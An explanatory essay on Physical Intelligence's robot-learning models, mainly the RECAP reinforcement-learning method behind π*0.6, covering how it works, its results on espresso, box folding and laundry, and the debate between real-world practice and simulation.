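In the Sequoia Capital interview, Hausman summed up π0 as showing that if you can collect data for a task, on any robot, a model should be able to learn to automate it. The paper is less confident. It says that some tasks did not work reliably and that nobody could yet predict how much data, or what kind, would be needed to perform them almost perfectly. Hausman's claim was also about whether a model can learn a task at all. He treated working in new places, and working well enough to be useful, as separate problems.

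π0.5, released in April 2025, took on the problem of new places. Hausman said that the company could bring a robot into a home it had never seen, where the counters, lighting and positions of objects were all different, and it would have some common sense about simple jobs such as cleaning up the kitchen. He added that it was "not perfect yet" and that the problem remained open. The only answer to generalisation he knew of in machine learning was diverse data, which was also the lesson Brohan and colleagues had drawn from RT-1. Diverse demonstrations could help a robot find its way around a strange kitchen, but it would still work at roughly the pace of the people who had recorded them.

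## Reinforcement learning on top of imitation: π*0.6

Hausman returned to RL for a practical reason. In the January 2026 Sequoia Capital interview, he said his company had been working on making espresso, assembling cardboard boxes and folding laundry, and noticed fairly early that more demonstrations of the same kind stopped helping. The company needed either a new way to collect data or a better idea of which data would raise performance, and he thought RL could help.

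He also argued that people can learn some things from videos and from each other, but "at some point you need to learn on the job", by trying the task and seeing what your actions do. He called learning this way a new capability for robots. He knew of many earlier attempts, but none that had worked at scale and well enough to justify deploying the robot. By that standard, his own MT-Opt had fallen short.

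Hausman gave no figures for the plateau, and the paper on the new model doesn't plot performance against the number of demonstrations, so outsiders can't tell how flat it was.

*π\*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) presents the company's answer, RECAP, short for "RL with Experience and Corrections via Advantage-conditioned Policies". The star in the model's name is the usual notation for an optimal policy. Hausman is one of the paper's 55 authors, who are listed alphabetically, and the contributions list credits him with data collection, policy research, robot infrastructure and writing. He was closely involved, but the list doesn't show whose idea the method was.

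### How RECAP works

RECAP starts from π0.6, a larger successor to π0.5, and a pre-training set of tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations. For each task, the team first fine-tunes the model on demonstrations of that task, which is ordinary imitation. The robot then attempts the task by itself. In some attempts, an operator takes over when the robot makes a mistake and shows it how to recover. A person marks each attempt as a success or a failure.

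The marks become rewards:

reward = 0 at the last step of a success; −C at the last step of a failure; −1 at every other step

C is a large number. There is no discount, so the return from any point in a successful attempt is minus the number of steps left. A separate, smaller network, the value function, learns to predict the return from the camera images and the instruction. It divides the possible returns into 201 bins and predicts a probability for each, much as RT-1 did for actions.

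RECAP then calculates an advantage over the next 50 steps, or one second of movement:

A = (sum of rewards over 50 steps) + V(50 steps later) − V(now)

Suppose the robot is folding a box and the value function predicts 400 more steps, so V is −400. A second later it predicts 320. The robot has used 50 steps to get 80 steps closer to finishing, so A = −50 − 320 + 400 = 30. Slow work and mistakes both lower A. If the prediction had only fallen to 380, A would be −30. If the robot had torn a flap and V had dropped to −2,000, A would be −1,650.

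Each action then gets a positive label if A is above a threshold and a negative label otherwise. The team usually set the threshold so that about 40% of the practice data was positive. For T-shirts and shorts, where the demonstration-trained policy was reliable but slow, they raised it so that only about 10% was.

The policy trains on all the data, good and bad, by the same kind of supervised learning as before. The one change is that its input now includes the words "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative". With *a* for the recorded action, *o* for the observation and the instruction, and α for a weight, the loss is:

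loss = − log π(a | o) − α log π(a | label, o)

During training, the team leaves out the label 30% of the time so that one network learns both terms. When the robot is deployed, its input always includes "Advantage: positive".

This improves the policy because asking for positive actions changes how often it chooses each one:

π(a | positive, o) ∝ π(a | o) × P(positive | a, o)

Suppose the robot grips a box by its edge in 80% of the recorded attempts and by its corner in 20%, and that 25% of the edge grips and 75% of the corner grips have a positive label. The policy will then choose the corner 43% of the time (0.15 out of 0.15 + 0.20). Another round of practice can shift the policy further. If the labels are accurate, the new policy should be at least as good as the mixture of behaviour in the data.

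Corrections always get a positive label, on the assumption that an expert's correction is a good action. Amin and colleagues acknowledge that this isn't always true, because taking over a moving robot is disruptive, and a person can't easily correct something as subtle as its overall speed. They use corrections to fix large mistakes and leave the finer points to practice. Each round retrains both networks from their pre-trained versions on all the task's data so far, which stops errors from building up across rounds. The conference version of the paper, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues' *π\*0.6* (2026), reports that a round takes about 200 hours on average on one Nvidia H100 chip.

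### Why not an older method?

Policy gradient methods raise or lower the probability of each action according to its advantage. They need the probability that the policy gave the action, which is hard to calculate for a flow matching model. They also work best with new attempts after every small update, which is impractical for a laboratory with a few real robots. RECAP avoids both problems because it trains the policy only to predict recorded actions.

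Unlike QT-Opt's Q-function, RECAP's value function doesn't take an action as input, so it can't compare possible actions to find the best one. It learns from how recorded attempts ended, whereas QT-Opt's training targets depend on its own predictions for the best next action. Learning from outcomes avoids the inflated values that trouble offline RL. Amin and colleagues accept that a Q-function might do better in principle, but found their version "simple and highly reliable". Hausman had liked QT-Opt for similar reasons in 2022.

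The most similar method in Hausman's earlier work is AW-Opt, whose actor learned only from successful attempts. RECAP keeps the failures and labels them, so one training set can combine demonstrations, corrections, and both good and bad attempts. In a 2021 talk, Hausman had asked for RL that could absorb varied data.

### Espresso, boxes and laundry

The team measured success and throughput (successful completions per hour). The table compares the final policies with the same model after fine-tuning on demonstrations alone.

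| Task and time limit | Data from practice | Result |
|---|---|---|
| T-shirts and shorts, 200 seconds | 300 attempts in each of two rounds, no corrections | Throughput up 50%; success above 90% |
| Varied laundry, 500 seconds | 450 attempts, plus 287 with corrections | Throughput more than doubled; failures about halved |
| Double espresso, 200 seconds | 414 attempts, plus 429 with corrections | Throughput more than doubled; failures about halved; success above 90% |
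| Box assembly, 600 seconds | 600 attempts, plus 360 with corrections, in each of two rounds | Throughput about doubled; about 90% success at folding and labelling |

The varied laundry included 11 kinds of clothing, but the figures are for button-up shirts, one of the hardest kinds. The success rate for these shirts stayed below 90%. For boxes, throughput fell after the first round and rose after the second.

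Most of the espresso gain must have come from speed. If failures halved and the final success rate was just over 90%, the initial rate was about 80%, and that improvement alone would raise throughput by only an eighth. Physical Intelligence's announcement, *π\*0.6* (2025), claims that the espresso success rate also more than doubled, which is hard to reconcile with the paper.

These policies needed much less practice than those in Hausman's Google projects. The T-shirt policy improved with 600 attempts, while QT-Opt used 580,000 to learn grasping. QT-Opt started from a crude script, but RECAP started with a policy that had already learned to fold a shirt from demonstrations, so RL only had to improve it.

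Amin and colleagues also report running the robots for 13 hours making espresso and for more than two hours folding unfamiliar laundry in a new home. Physical Intelligence reports 59 chocolate boxes assembled in a real factory and 50 items of laundry folded, and gives start and finish times for the espresso run that are 18 hours apart. Hausman said in the interview that a robotics company can film as many takes as it needs to get one that looks perfect, and that reliability was the biggest obstacle to deployment. Long runs are better evidence of reliability than a short clip, though a count of the failures during them would be better still.

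On T-shirts and shorts, Amin and colleagues compared RECAP with two other ways of using the same data. Advantage-weighted regression, the weighted cloning that AW-Opt had built on, produced a policy that had a reasonable success rate but worked much more slowly. A version of PPO, a popular policy gradient method, stayed stable only when the team limited it to very small changes. Neither method improved much on the starting policy. This is good evidence for RECAP when practice data is scarce and old, but it isn't a fair test of PPO in general, because PPO normally collects new attempts as it trains.

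The T-shirt policy improved without any corrections, which is the best evidence that the method does more than imitate corrections. When Amin and colleagues removed the robot's own attempts from the training data for this task, performance fell. They found that the relative value of corrections and practice depended on the task, and that using both was generally best.

In another test, the team laid a T-shirt on the table in a position that often made the starting policy fold it with the collar facing down. After two rounds of 600 attempts, the robot got the collar right 97% of the time. According to the main text, this result came from RL without corrections, but an appendix to the 2025 version lists 658 correction episodes for the same experiment, so it's unclear how much of the improvement came from practice alone.

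Springenberg's favourite example was the correction of a robot that pressed its coffee grounds far too hard. It became gentle after people corrected it in just 30 to 50 attempts, which surprised him because the model had trained on millions.

RECAP still depends on people to judge attempts, step in and reset the scene, much as MT-Opt needed people to invent and label tasks. The robot also explores very little beyond small random variations on what it already does, so it is unlikely to discover a completely new way to fold a shirt unless an operator shows it one.

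Each policy was also a specialist. When interviewer Sonya Huang asked whether learning to press coffee better would help a robot fold boxes, Springenberg said no. He called RECAP a "repeatable recipe" and expected some transfer between similar movements as the company scaled it up. Hausman said he saw generalisation coming from pre-training instead. New tasks became easier to add as the company trained on more of them, and he expected data from deployed robots to continue this trend.

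### Too little signal, and the wrong place to practise

Huang also cited AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's comparison of RL to slurping bits through a straw. An attempt at making espresso can last 10,000 steps and yield only a single success or failure signal. Hausman, who defines RL broadly, replied that the objection applies to particular methods and that value functions and temporal difference learning avoid it. He said roboticists had to develop such efficient methods because they lack the perfect simulator that language models have, and he thought other fields would eventually need them too.

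Springenberg had just given the example of a robot failing to insert the coffee machine's filter holder. The value function's prediction dropped 30 or 40 steps before the failure, when he could not yet see anything wrong in the video. Training on other tasks improved these predictions, so knowledge carried over between tasks in the value function, though not in the practised skills.

This is a good reply as long as the value function is accurate. Each attempt still supplies only one mark, and the value function can spread it over thousands of steps only because it was trained on many other attempts. RECAP also doesn't use temporal difference learning, so its results support only half of Hausman's answer.

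Simulation would provide far more attempts, but Hausman doubted that anyone could model everything a robot might handle. Springenberg gave an example from the box factory, where a new shipment of cardboard had poor perforations, so the flat sheets stuck together and the robot picked up two at once. Nobody would have thought to put that in a simulator, but the real robot encountered it and learned to put the extra sheet back.

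Kyle Vedder, who writes about robot learning, starts from a similar position but reaches the opposite conclusion about where robots will practice. In *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda*, he argues that robotics will follow language models, which first imitated huge amounts of text and then improved through RL. He says imitation taught chatbots to guess confidently when they didn't know the answer, and RL mostly fixed this by scoring whole attempts. He thinks robots trained by imitation have a similar reliability problem, and that people can't keep correcting them by hand for every new task. Hausman could agree with nearly all of this, but Vedder has "a high degree of confidence" that the practice will take place in traditional simulators, with robots going from the real world into simulation and back.

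The record so far favours Hausman. In *This robotics concept helps explain the jaggedness of frontier capabilities*, Lee (2026) describes how the company Figure trained a robot to walk in simulation and transferred the result to a real robot without changes, but adds that the approach works less well for many other tasks. Still, Hausman's argument is strongest for a robot that must do everything. RECAP trains one specialist at a time, and a box-folding specialist doesn't need a model of the whole world, only of cardboard and the various ways it can be difficult to fold. A simulator could also reset and score attempts automatically, which would remove much of the human work that RECAP still needs.

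The two positions also differ less in practice than they sound. Springenberg said the company was exploring simulation as a research tool. Hausman was happy to use it for getting started, but doubted that it could replace real-world experience.

### Deployment and the models of 2026

Hausman expected most of that experience to come from robots at work. He said the field was still in a "bootstrap phase", when any helpful data was welcome, including human videos and simulation. Once robots were good enough to deploy, they would collect far more data, eventually more than the whole internet holds. The cost would be "basically negative", because the robots would earn money as they recorded. He had thought commercial deployment would take about five years, but the company made its first about two months before the interview. He wanted to begin with jobs where 95% reliability is acceptable, such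 as folding laundry, and avoid those where a failure would be catastrophic.

This plan makes RL, or something like it, more important than its use on three tasks would suggest. Deployed robots mostly record their own behaviour, including slow and failed attempts, and plain behaviour cloning would copy all of it. The episode notes for Hausman's March 2026 interview with The Generalist list "the return of reinforcement learning" just after the importance of real-world data. They also mention how deployment could create a "data flywheel", in which better robots bring in more data, which improves the robots further.

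Physical Intelligence's next general model used supervised learning to copy the better behaviour that RL had produced. *π0.7* (April 2026) describes a single model trained on many kinds of data, including data from the RECAP experiments, with notes on the speed and quality of each attempt. At run time, a user can ask for fast, high-quality work. The model matched the success rates of the separate RECAP specialists on laundry, espresso and boxes, and sometimes beat their throughput.

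π0.7 therefore removes the need for a separate model for each of these tasks. It doesn't show that practising one task improves another, because the model trained on experience from all of them. It could also learn without RL or further remote control. People talked a robot through cooking a sweet potato in an air fryer, step by step, and the company then trained the part of the system that plans the steps to give those instructions itself.

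Physical Intelligence's *Precise Manipulation with Efficient Online RL* (March 2026) describes a faster RL method for the most delicate few seconds of a task, such as lining up a screwdriver with a tiny screw. The large model stays fixed and supplies a proposed movement and a compact summary of its observations, called an RL token. A small actor learns to adjust the movement using scores from a small critic. Both update on the robot itself hundreds of times a second, which makes this online RL, whereas RECAP has separate rounds of practice and training.

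In *RL Token*, by Xu, Springenberg and five colleagues, a robot learned to plug in an Ethernet cable with 15 minutes of practice data, though resets and other overheads extended the session to two hours. Its median attempt took 66 steps, compared with 146 for human operators and 228 for the original model. Half of its attempts were faster than any demonstration in the data set, which is clear evidence that RL can make a robot outperform the people who taught it. The method is actor-critic, the type Hausman had found fragile in 2022, but here the actor starts from a movement that is already nearly right. Hausman is not an author of the paper.

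Customers have seen less of RL. In February 2026, Physical Intelligence (2026) published results from two partners, and the charts label every model as supervised fine-tuning, which here means imitation. Weave, whose robots fold clothes in a San Francisco laundromat, found that adding its own data to π0.6's pre-training halved human interventions. Ultra, which packs online orders, reported a full warehouse shift in which the robot worked autonomously 96.4% of the time. Neither partner compared imitation with RL, so their results are not evidence against RECAP, but they show that imitation alone could support paid work three months after RECAP's release.

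In October, Physical Intelligence opened its models to other developers through an online service. The company's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) describes a routine of collecting demonstrations, training a model, testing it on the robot and using the failures to decide what to collect next. In this routine, people study the failures and record better examples, whereas RECAP would train on the failures themselves.
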